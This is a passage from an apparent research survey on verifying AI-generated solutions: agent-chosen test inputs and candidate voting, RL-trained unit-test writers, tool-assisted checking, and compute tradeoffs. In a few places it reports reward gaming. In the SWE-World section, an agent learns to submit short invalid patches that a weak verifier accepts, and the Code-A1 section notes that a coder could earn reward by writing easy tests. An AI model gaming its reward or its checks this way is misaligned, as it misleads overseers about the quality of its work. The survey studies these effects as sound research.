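If a candidate solution is already a program, a computer can run it without translation. But a new programming problem rarely comes with a complete set of tests, so the verifier has to write its own. It can write full tests, each with an input and an expected output, or write only inputs and compare how the candidates behave on them.

### Inputs that separate two programs

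Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Program A sorts the list and returns the second number from the top. Program B removes duplicates first. On the list 3, 1, 2, both return 2, so this input can't show that one program is better than the other, whatever the right answer is. On 5, 5, 2, A returns 5 and B returns 2, so at least one of them is wrong.

The disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. If the task had asked for the runner-up's score in a contest where two people tied for first, the outputs would not change, but A would be right. To decide between them, a verifier can work out the expected output from the problem statement or look at what other candidates return.

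Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, use the other candidates. On each input, they group the candidates by output and give one vote to every candidate in the largest group. If $v_{i,j}$ is the size of candidate $i$'s group on input $j$, its total over $M$ inputs is

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[v_{i,j} = \max_t v_{t,j}\right]$$

and the system returns the candidate with the highest total. This makes majority voting possible for code, because correct programs should give the same outputs. If three of five candidates remove duplicates, each of the three gains a vote on 5, 5, 2 and the other two gain nothing. On 3, 1, 2, all five gain a vote and the ranking stays the same.

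Random inputs often fail to distinguish between candidate programs. On problems from USACO, an American programming olympiad, voting on 16 inputs from the official tests selected better programs than voting on 64 random inputs, even though the system didn't see the official outputs.

### Training an agent to find these inputs

The agentic verifier receives a problem and two candidate programs. It can run both on inputs of its choice, read the results and try again. It then writes a short program that generates the final input.

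Ma and colleagues first had a 235-billion-parameter model attempt many of these tasks. They kept about 60,000 attempts that ended in a valid input on which the two candidates differed, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them. They then trained this model with GRPO, using the reward

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x \text{ is invalid or missing} \\ 0 & \text{if the two outputs are the same} \\ 1 & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

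The reward doesn't depend on which candidate is right. The validity check is necessary because two correct programs could behave differently on an input that breaks the problem's stated limits. For GRPO, the researchers favoured pairs of programs that behave differently on only a few inputs.

The table gives accuracy when choosing among 64 programs written by a 235-billion-parameter coding model. The methods that run code used 512 inputs or tests per problem.

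| Selection method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 75.4% | 74.7% | 37.1% | 23.6% | 39.7% |
| Reward model that scores the text | 73.6% | 74.9% | 34.9% | 22.0% | 34.4% |
| Full tests written by a model (CodeRM) | 77.5% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 27.1% | 45.1% |
| Voting on random inputs | 82.2% | 78.9% | 44.2% | 29.7% | 45.4% |
| Voting on the agentic verifier's inputs | 84.1% | 82.9% | 48.6% | 31.2% | 50.9% |

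Voting on random inputs gave much of the improvement, and the trained verifier added another 1.5 to 5.5 points. Training helped more than using a larger model. With 64 inputs per problem on OJBench, a set of hard contest problems, untrained models with 30 and 235 billion parameters reached 43.3% and 43.2% as verifiers, while the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 47.3%.

Accuracy also kept rising as the verifier supplied more inputs, while the other methods levelled off earlier. However, this comparison is based on the number of inputs, not the compute used to produce them. The agentic verifier needs a separate session of reasoning and running code for each input, while one random generator program can produce many inputs.

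The largest gains came on hard problems. On the hard part of OJBench, a random candidate from the larger coder was right 9.9% of the time, voting on random inputs reached 24.7%, and the agentic verifier reached 44.0%. On easy problems, both voting methods scored above 99%. With a 30-billion-parameter coder, the agentic verifier again scored higher than random inputs on hard problems (20.7% versus 11.9%), but random inputs did slightly better on medium ones (82.7% versus 80.0%).

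These figures can't cover the same problems as the overall results, because no mix of easy, medium and hard problems would produce both the 37.1% and the 48.6% in the table. The breakdown may leave out problems that no candidate solved. If so, the gain over all hard problems would be smaller.

### Training models to write full tests

A full test can be wrong in a way that an input can't, because its expected output may be incorrect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such tests still select the right program. Let $p_u$ be the share of tests that are correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A right program passes exactly the correct tests, so its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

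$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If $\mu$ is positive, adding tests makes it increasingly certain that the right program passes more of them than the wrong one. Suppose only 30% of tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. Then $\mu$ is 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11, so the right program still wins given enough tests. The incorrect tests do little damage because a wrong program rarely makes the same mistake as the test. If the answer can only be yes or no, the mistakes coincide much more often. If $p_{00}$ rises from 10% to 50%, $\mu$ falls to −0.17, and more tests make the wrong program more likely to win.

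The result assumes that tests are independent. In the CURE method, one model writes both the programs and the tests, so a single misreading of the problem can affect them all.

CURE samples 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and uses reference tests to identify the correct programs. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. Otherwise, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. For example, if six programs are correct and ten are wrong, a test that accepts all six correct programs and rejects seven wrong ones gets a reward of 7. A test that every program passes gets 0. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with a simpler reward, which gave 1 to any test that all the correct programs passed, $p_{01}$ was 42.2% and $p_{00}$ was 14.7%. With CURE's reward, they were 36.5% and 9.1%.

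*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to read a faulty program and write a test that exposes the fault. Once a test does so, the system looks for another faulty program that passes it, and training continues on this harder case. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coder and a tester with opposing rewards. The two are separate models because a single model that could read its own program before writing the tests could earn reward by writing easy ones.

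The table gives the share of tests with a wrong expected output, for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | What a test earns reward for | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Rejecting wrong programs while accepting all correct ones | 64–81% | 21–54% |
| ATGen | A right expected output, and exposing the fault | 73% | 26% |
| Code-A1 | Being valid and right, and being harder to pass than earlier tests | 72% | 63% |

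The range for CURE covers five benchmarks. Each method used different test problems, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. Every trained model still wrote many wrong tests.

The ATGen experiments show why the rate is hard to reduce. Unusual inputs expose the most faults, but their correct outputs are the hardest to predict. When training rewarded fault-exposing inputs even if the expected output was wrong, 62.6% of inputs exposed the fault, but only 44.7% of expected outputs were right. With the standard reward, the figures were 47.1% and 65.6%. The share of tests that were correct and exposed the fault stayed at about 30% either way. Training against harder programs raised this share from 34.0% to 37.0% in the main experiment. An earlier test writer from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), trained by SFT on tests whose expected outputs came from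 reference programs, reached 16.2%.

Better tests also improve selection, but by varying amounts. On the coding benchmark APPS, selecting programs with ten ATGen tests per problem gave 35.0% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for the SFT test writer and 38.3% for human-written tests. Using tests from a 4-billion-parameter CURE model instead of GPT-4o-mini's own tests raised GPT-4o-mini's best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 5.5 points. For Code-A1, replacing an untrained 3-billion-parameter tester with the trained one raised the trained coder's score only from 67.45% to 67.81%.

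Training still needs some reference for correct behaviour. CURE uses reference tests, and Code-A1 uses a reference program to correct the tester's wrong outputs before it runs the tests on the coder's programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes that UTRL, which also trains a tester against a coder, needs a reference too. *CVeDRL* (2026) adds line coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test runs, to its reward for correct tests. But a test can run every line without exposing a fault, as the list 3, 1, 2 could with program A.

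### Calling tools while checking

Solutions to mathematics problems also contain parts that a computer can run. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate at checking calculations as the calculations involved more three-digit numbers, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. They therefore have the small model turn a solution's calculations into code, which a Python interpreter runs. The system discards the solution if the result doesn't match, and a process verifier or a generative verifier scores the remaining solutions. For factual questions, the tool is a search of Wikipedia abstracts.

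The models learn to write tests and call tools by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples from larger models. On 500 MATH problems with 64 solutions each, a 1-billion-parameter generative verifier with the tool check did better than an 8-billion-parameter one without it. The code took about 611 tokens per solution, compared with 4,431 for the verifier's critique.

The benefit shrank as the generative verifier grew, which may explain why running code added only 0.6 points to the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM. The tool check also lowered accuracy on geometry and on the hardest MATH problems. The second stage can't recover a correct solution once the tool check rejects it.

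In *START*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a model that checks its own work as it solves a problem. They found that prompting QwQ-32B-Preview didn't make it use Python during its long reasoning, so they inserted hints, such as a suggestion to try Python, after words like "Wait" or just before the reasoning ended. They kept solutions to problems that the model had solved only with the hints, fine-tuned the model on those solutions, and then used the fine-tuned model to generate a larger training set.

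With START, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 41.4% to 47.3% on LiveCodeBench. A control model, fine-tuned on solutions to the same problems without tools, reached only 53.3% and 42.1%, so most of the improvement came from using the tool. START doesn't score other models' solutions, so it can't serve directly as the verifier in best-of-N.

ToolVerifier (Mekala et al., 2024) checks tool calls. When several tools or arguments look suitable, the model generates a question that contrasts the closest options and uses its answer to choose between them. This can prevent a bad call, but it doesn't show that the final solution is correct.

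### Learning at test time with a weak verifier

Two recent methods go beyond test-time scaling as defined here, because they update the model's weights while it works on the test problems. One of them, test-time reinforcement learning, samples many solutions to an unlabelled problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards solutions that agree with it. If the most common answer is wrong, this training makes the model give it more often.

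*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) gives extra votes to solutions whose answers match the output of code written to check them. Suppose six of ten solutions answer 13.3 and four answer 20, and the code confirms only three, all with the answer 20. If a confirmed solution counts twice, 20 wins by seven votes to six. Compared with ordinary voting, the extra votes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH problems.

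Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, avoid using a verifier for the target problem during training, because it may be weak or absent. One copy of the model invents related problems, and another learns to solve them. For each invented problem, the first copy writes a reference program, then derives the problem statement and test inputs from it. Running the program supplies the expected outputs. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the first copy's reward is

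$$1 - 2\left|\bar r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

This is highest when half the attempts succeed, which is also when GRPO's updates are largest. On difficult LiveCodeBench problems with no verifier available, the method raised the average accuracy of eight answers by 35 percentage points. It gave almost no benefit on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time.

### Where execution falls short

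Comparing candidates' outputs avoids relying on expected outputs that may be wrong, but it only works if the most common behaviour is correct. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested a similar voting method on its own. It worked well when the correct behaviour was the most common, did much worse when it was second, and failed when it was third or lower. Better test inputs can't fix this, because they only separate the correct candidates more clearly from a larger group of wrong ones.

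Some problems also have several right answers. If a task asks for any shortest route between two places, two correct programs may return different routes, and the agentic verifier would be rewarded as if this disagreement were useful. Ma and colleagues tried to remove such problems from their training data by discarding inputs on which too many reference programs disagreed.

Even official tests can miss faults. In one problem, a program must maximise a score by repeatedly removing two neighbouring numbers from a list and adding their difference to the score. Two programs passed every benchmark test, but the agentic verifier generated a list on which they disagreed: 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96. One returned the correct maximum, 159, while the other returned 167 because it did not enforce the rule that the numbers must be neighbours. Code-A1's tester found a similar gap in the human-written tests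 for a task to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero. One program passed those tests but mishandled repeated sets, and the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 exposed the error.

When running code is too slow or expensive, a model can try to predict the result. *RM-RF* (2026) trains a reward model to judge unit tests without running them, using labels from earlier test runs in Java, Python and Go. This saves computing, but the verifier is again a neural network. Written proofs and essays contain little that can be run, apart from an occasional calculation or counterexample.

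## Accuracy, cost and generalisation compared

Programs can answer some questions about code, but most other solutions still need a neural verifier. Researchers often compare neural verifiers on ProcessBench, and Fan and colleagues, who developed TIPS, published an unusually wide set of scores on it. The table gives F1 for finding the first wrong step on the easiest part of the benchmark (GSM8K), on the hardest (Omni-MATH), and averaged over all four parts.

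| Verifier | Source of supervision | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Math-Shepherd* data | Monte Carlo labels | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | Human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | Human labels and another model's critiques | 65.3 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | Monte Carlo labels and another model's critiques | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
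| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo labels and another model's labels | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| TIPS, 4B reasoning model | Whether each solution is right | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| The same 4B model, untrained | None | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Among the trained verifiers, those using Monte Carlo labels score lowest and those using plain outcome labels score highest, even though outcome labels are the cheapest to collect. But the verifiers differ in more than supervision. The two 7-billion-parameter verifiers are classifiers, while TIPS writes out its checking and started from a newer model with reasoning training. Scores also vary widely within one kind of supervision. SCAN, which cleans its Monte Carlo labels, reached 61.7 on a newer 4-billion-parameter model,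 more than twice the score in the first row. Checking each step eight times also raised the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM's score above that of the 32-billion-parameter version in the table.

### Several methods on one base model

Fan and colleagues also trained rival methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that does not use long reasoning. These included SCAN, AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from a model trained only on outcome labels. The last column gives accuracy when each verifier chooses among eight solutions, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Majority voting scored 67.8% on the same solutions, and a perfect selector would have scored 78.1%.

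| Verifier | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| SCAN | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| AutoPSV, 197,000 solutions | 63.6 | 34.8 | 45.3 | 67.4% |
| ImplicitPRM, 197,000 solutions | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| TIPS, 3,200 solutions | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 | 72.8% |

The untrained judge did better on average than all three verifiers that return only scores. SCAN did much better than the judge on GSM8K but much worse on Omni-MATH, probably because a classifier can't work through a difficult step in writing. TIPS was only 3.3 points ahead of SCAN on GSM8K but 24 points ahead on Omni-MATH.

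This comparison holds the base model fixed but not the compute. TIPS writes about 1,800 tokens per check, while the score-only verifiers write none. The scores for the competing methods also come from Fan and colleagues' own versions of them. Still, earlier experiments with a fixed base model also favoured written checking. GenPRM scored 15 points lower when trained to answer without an analysis, and ThinkPRM beat a classifier built on the same reasoning model. The matched experiments therefore give clearer evidence for written checking than for any one kind of label.

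TIPS beat the untrained judge by 1.2 points in choosing answers (best-of-8), a much smaller gain than on ProcessBench. Earlier comparisons showed the same pattern.

### Why ThinkPRM has two sets of scores

Fan and colleagues report scores for ThinkPRM-14B of 53.9 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 52.9 on the Omni-MATH part. Khalifa and colleagues, who trained the model, report 87.3 and 85.7. The results probably differ because Khalifa and colleagues scored only the yes-or-no verdict on each solution, not the position of the first wrong step.

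If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4 and the verifier rejects it because of step 7, theverdict is right but the position is wrong. The random-guessing scores that Khalifa and colleagues give for the two parts, 39.1 and 32.7, also suggest a yes-or-no task. A verifier that guessed at random among ten steps and "no error" would be right one time in 11, for an F1 of about 9.

ThinkPRM's score of 87.3 doesn't show that it beats TIPS, because TIPS scored 83.5 on OlympiadBench at a harder task. The 87.3 may still be a fair figure for a verifier that only has to accept or reject whole solutions.

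### The price of 32 critiques

ProcessBench doesn't count the cost of checking, but a system with a fixed budget has to choose between checking its solutions and sampling more of them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. Let $S$ be the number of solutions, $V$ the number of critiques of each, and $\lambda$ the length of a critique relative to a solution. If one model does both jobs, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

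$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

The fine-tuned verifiers could write up to 2,048 tokens and the generators up to 1,024, so $\lambda$ was set to 2. Critiquing one solution 32 times therefore takes as much compute as generating 64 more solutions. Generating eight solutions and critiquing each 32 times takes as much compute as generating 8 × (1 + 64) = 520 solutions, so the alternative is a majority vote over 520 solutions.

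If each solution has a 5% chance of being right, the eight solutions include a right one only 34% of the time, and no verifier can pick a right one more often than that. The 520 solutions would include about 26 right ones on average, but voting still fails if some wrong answer is more common. Critiques are therefore most useful when sampling has produced right answers that voting can't pick out.

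An 8-billion-parameter Llama verifier with 32 critiques per solution seemed four times as efficient as voting when only solutions were counted, but it needed eight times as much compute to match voting once the critiques were included.

| Generator and test | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8%, with 128× the compute |
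| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4%, with 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned on MATH | 16× | Nearly double, with 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Untrained | 4× | 1.7%, with 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | Untrained | – | 2.5%, with 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Untrained | 4× | 2.5%, with 16× |

Most of the gains are small even at these budgets. A 3.8% gain on the 128-problem MATH test is about five problems, and a 2.5% gain on the 64-question GPQA test is fewer than two questions.

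Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide a growing compute budget $C$ between solutions and critiques. For the Llama verifier on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

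Three limitations keep these results from being a general case against generative verifiers. First, the compute formula assumes that the verifier is as large as the generator. Compute per token is roughly proportional to model size, so if a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier checked solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator, the same 32 critiques would take about as much compute as generating three solutions, rather than 64. Second, the fine-tuned verifiers were trained with SFT alone, which in the experiments by Yang and colleagues gave almost no gain over voting until RL followed. Third, the study selected the solution with the highest score instead of using the scores to weight a vote.

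For proofs, where voting isn't available, a generative verifier has to compete with other verifiers instead.

### A classifier on the same budget

Montgomery and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, at equal compute, with Heimdall, the 32-billion-parameter generative verifier that Shi and Jin trained with RL. They combined each verifier's scores with the votes. The table gives average times per AIME 2025 problem, in seconds on one GPU.

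| | 2 solutions | 4 solutions | 16 solutions | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 277 | 288 | 783 | 1,434 |
| Scoring them with the classifier | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Checking each twice with Heimdall | 559 | 657 | 1,826 | 3,424 |

The classifier adds about 0.1% to the time needed to generate 32 solutions, while checking each solution twice with Heimdall more than triples that time. When Heimdall was limited to two checks per solution, the classifier gave higher accuracy at every time budget below 22.5 minutes.

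The paper's headline result is that the classifier system leads the Heimdall system by 15.3 points with a budget of about 14 minutes. Based on the times in the table, Heimdall can write and check only two solutions in 14 minutes, while the classifier system can choose among 16. At about 16 minutes, Heimdall can choose among four, and the classifier's lead falls to 2.8 points.

Montgomery and colleagues also counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), which measure compute independently of the hardware. The classifier performs better below $2.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs per problem, which is enough for about 34 solutions scored by the classifier or about nine solutions checked twice each by Heimdall. Above that level, additional solutions help less and less, and careful checking becomes the better use of compute. This is consistent with Heimdall's lead over voting in Shi and Jin's largest runs.

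Much of the difference in compute comes from the verifiers' sizes. Heimdall used nearly 76 times as many FLOPs as the classifier to check the same 32 solutions once, but it also has about 21 times as many parameters. The study didn't include a small generative verifier, which would have reduced the difference. The break-even point comes from a single 30-problem test.

The classifier is the safer choice at small budgets because it adds little compute to sampling. When combined with the votes, it improved on majority voting by up to 5.1 points on AIME 2025 with 2% more compute.

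### A generative verifier for software tasks

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from generative verification. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from GitHub projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) for each issue and succeeds if the patch passes all the designated tests. Running these tests requires a container with all the software the project depends on. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict the test report instead and then give a verdict.

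The agent wrote eight patches for each issue, the model judged each patch three times, and the system submitted the patch with the highest average score. This raised the success rate from 55.0% with one patch to 68.2%. Two other verifiers, which score the record of the agent's work using the probabilities of "yes" and "no", reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

This comparison is uneven because the generative model's input includes the benchmark's unit tests and the reference patch. A model given the reference solution isn't a verifier in the usual sense. A developer with a new issue has no reference patch to provide, and one who has the tests could run them directly. The system is useful for training agents without containers on issues that already have solutions. But the 13-point gain doesn't show how well a generative verifier would work on a new issue, so it isn't evidence against the equal-budget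 studies.

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning by training the model on 4,000 examples with reasoning and on 4,000 without it. The version trained with reasoning predicted success or failure correctly 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the version trained without it. When a version without reasoning supplied the reward for training an agent, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the model wrongly accepted. With the reasoning version, the reward rose steadily and the agent's work did not degrade in this way.

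### Harder problems and stronger models

Written checking helps most on hard problems. Singhi and colleagues found that, at large budgets, their fine-tuned verifier achieved a relative improvement over voting of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH, but much smaller gains on the easiest. TIPS's lead over SCAN also grew with difficulty. Khalifa and colleagues suggest setting the amount of checking by difficulty, which would avoid generating long critiques for problems that voting already gets right.

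A verifier also has to work on solutions from generators stronger than those it was trained on. Montgomery and colleagues tested their classifier on solutions from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and combining its scores with the votes beat plain voting at every size. However, the classifier had trained on solutions from ten models, including the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so the test solutions were not very different from its training data. Its error rate may also have changed with generator size, even though the combined method always beat voting. Iyengar found that judges accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when stronger generators wrote them. This problem can go unnoticed in a system that also uses votes, because the votes improve as the generator does.

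A verifier's mathematical ability is an imperfect guide to how well it checks solutions. GooseReason-4B solved 62.5% of AIME 2026 problems, compared with 53.3% for the ordinary TIPS model, but scored five points lower on ProcessBench. Qwen3-30B, a larger reasoning model without verifier training, solved 86.7% and scored 80.3 on ProcessBench, while the TIPS reasoning model solved only 80.8% but scored 85.2. Ability still seems to help among models without verifier training, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored only 60.3 before that training, compared with Qwen3-30B's 80.3.

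### Beyond mathematics

Evidence on transfer to other subjects is mixed for both kinds of verifier. Khalifa and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fragile outside their training domain, because their own classifier did poorly on physics questions and a published mathematics classifier did poorly on programming problems. But Montgomery and colleagues' classifier, also trained only on mathematics, helped on GPQA's biology, physics and chemistry questions. Pessimistic verification with its scores reached 65.6%, compared with 63.5% for majority voting.

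The training data may explain the difference. Montgomery and colleagues trained their classifier on solutions from ten models, to problems from sources ranging from school exams to olympiads. Khalifa and colleagues trained theirs on PRM800K, which has solutions from one family of models to problems from one dataset. But the first classifier learned to rank whole solutions and the second to mark steps, so it would take a further experiment to confirm that the variety of the data is the cause.

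Generative verifiers don't always transfer well either, as Lee and colleagues found across 14 subject areas and Fan and colleagues found on agent tasks. Even within mathematics, transfer can require a lot of compute. The verifier that Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned on MATH nearly doubled voting's accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems, but it needed 256 times the compute to do so.

### Whether a verifier still needs training

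*LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses existing models without further training and changes how it reads their scores. An ordinary judge rates a solution from, say, 1 to 5 and returns the most likely rating. The new method returns the average rating, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives to each possible score $v_g$:

$$R = \sum_{g} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here $\phi(v_g)$ is the numerical value of the score. Suppose a judge gives one solution a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge rates both 4, while the weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1. The full method scores three criteria separately on a 20-point scale and repeats each judgement eight times.

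On one programming task, a correct attempt included a check of its faster database query against the original, while a failed attempt included no check of its query on the real database. An ordinary judge rated the two equal in 88 of 100 trials. The weighted 20-point score was higher for the correct attempt in 77 trials and for the failed one in 23. Across a larger sample from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, the ordinary judge gave tied ratings to 26.7% of pairs, while the weighted score produced no ties. One weighted judgement per attempt was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ones.

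The method improved results on three agent benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attempts | One attempt | With the verifier | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | Five by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% | – |

The verifier captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, the best of the three generators scored 76.8% alone, so using all three with a verifier added only 1.4 points. The verifier in both cases was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5, so a verifier can help even when it is weaker than the generator.

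None of these three tests included a trained verifier for comparison. Another test, on robot videos, compared the method with trained reward models at picking which of two videos showed more progress. Using the method, an untrained 35-billion-parameter model was right on 87.4% of pairs, compared with 81.4% for the best trained model, which had 8 billion parameters. With ordinary whole-number scores, the same 35-billion-parameter model was right on only 70.8%, so its size alone can't explain the result.

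Checking takes a lot of compute even without training. Each pair of attempts is judged eight times on each of three criteria, which makes 24 judgements per pair. Five attempts form ten pairs, so comparing them all takes 240 judgements, each of which reads two complete records of an agent's work. For larger numbers of candidates, the method includes a tournament that skips many pairs. For example, with 20 candidates, three of which serve as reference points, it makes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

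In mathematics, verifier training hardly improved answer selection for a model that could already reason. TIPS raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's best-of-8 score by only half a point, despite a large gain on ProcessBench. Before training, the model scored only 52.1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, although it solves 80% of AIME 2026 problems. The arithmetic can hardly have been too difficult for it, so it probably lost many points because of how it labelled steps. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to mark the first error correctly, which matters little for choosing an answer but a great deal for revising a solution.

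The case for training is stronger with smaller or less capable models. Singhi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier matched the accuracy of the untrained version with up to 16 times less compute. ThinkPRM's training also removed most of the unreadable verdicts from three of its four base models. But o1-mini scored higher on ProcessBench than every trained verifier in Fan and colleagues' comparison, so a developer should test a capable untrained judge before paying to train a verifier.

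### The approaches side by side

The table combines these comparisons with the results from earlier sections. Costs are approximate because the experiments used models of very different sizes.

| Approach | Labels needed | Training cost | Cost per check | Main failure | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Right and wrong solutions, or step labels | Low once labels exist | One pass, no written text | High scores for convincing wrong solutions | Weighting votes on a small budget |
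| SFT on critiques | Outcome labels and a teacher's critiques | Moderate, mostly for writing and filtering critiques | One or more critiques | Right verdicts for wrong reasons | Preparing a model for RL |
| DPO | Pairs of right and wrong solutions or critiques | About a fifth of GRPO's at 14B in *Aletheia* | One pass for solution pairs, a critique for critique pairs | Fixed pairs that stop resembling the model's own output | Larger judges when training compute is limited |
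| Fine-tuned reasoning model | As few as 1,000 critiques that match step labels | 1.5 to 4.5 GPU-hours for the larger ThinkPRM models | Up to 8,192 tokens for ThinkPRM | Noisy labels and long solutions outside mathematics | Checking hard mathematics with few human labels |
| RL on the verdict | Outcome labels, 3,200 solutions for TIPS | High, with several critiques per example | About 1,800 tokens for the ordinary TIPS model, more for reasoning models | Shortcuts and lucky guesses | Finding errors in mathematics, and selection at large budgets |
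| RL on verdict and critique | Expert marks for proofs and critiques | Very high, including expert time | Long critiques, often repeated | Blind spots shared with the checking model | Grading and revising proofs |
| Value function or joint training | Final answers | High, often with two models | One pass for a value, more for a critique | Judging prospects instead of correctness, or sharing the generator's mistakes | Guiding a search and rewarding a generator |
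| Translation into code or logic | None for prompted methods, known answers for ENVISIONS | None to high | A translation, plus a solver run in some methods | A translation that doesn't match the problem | Labelling training steps, and problems close to formal logic |
| Written tests and tools | Reference tests or programs | High with RL, lower with SFT | Writing and running code | Wrong expected outputs, or a popular wrong behaviour | Choosing among programs |
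| Untrained judge | None | None | From one critique to hundreds of judgements per task | Unreadable verdicts from small models | Tasks with a capable general model and few labels |
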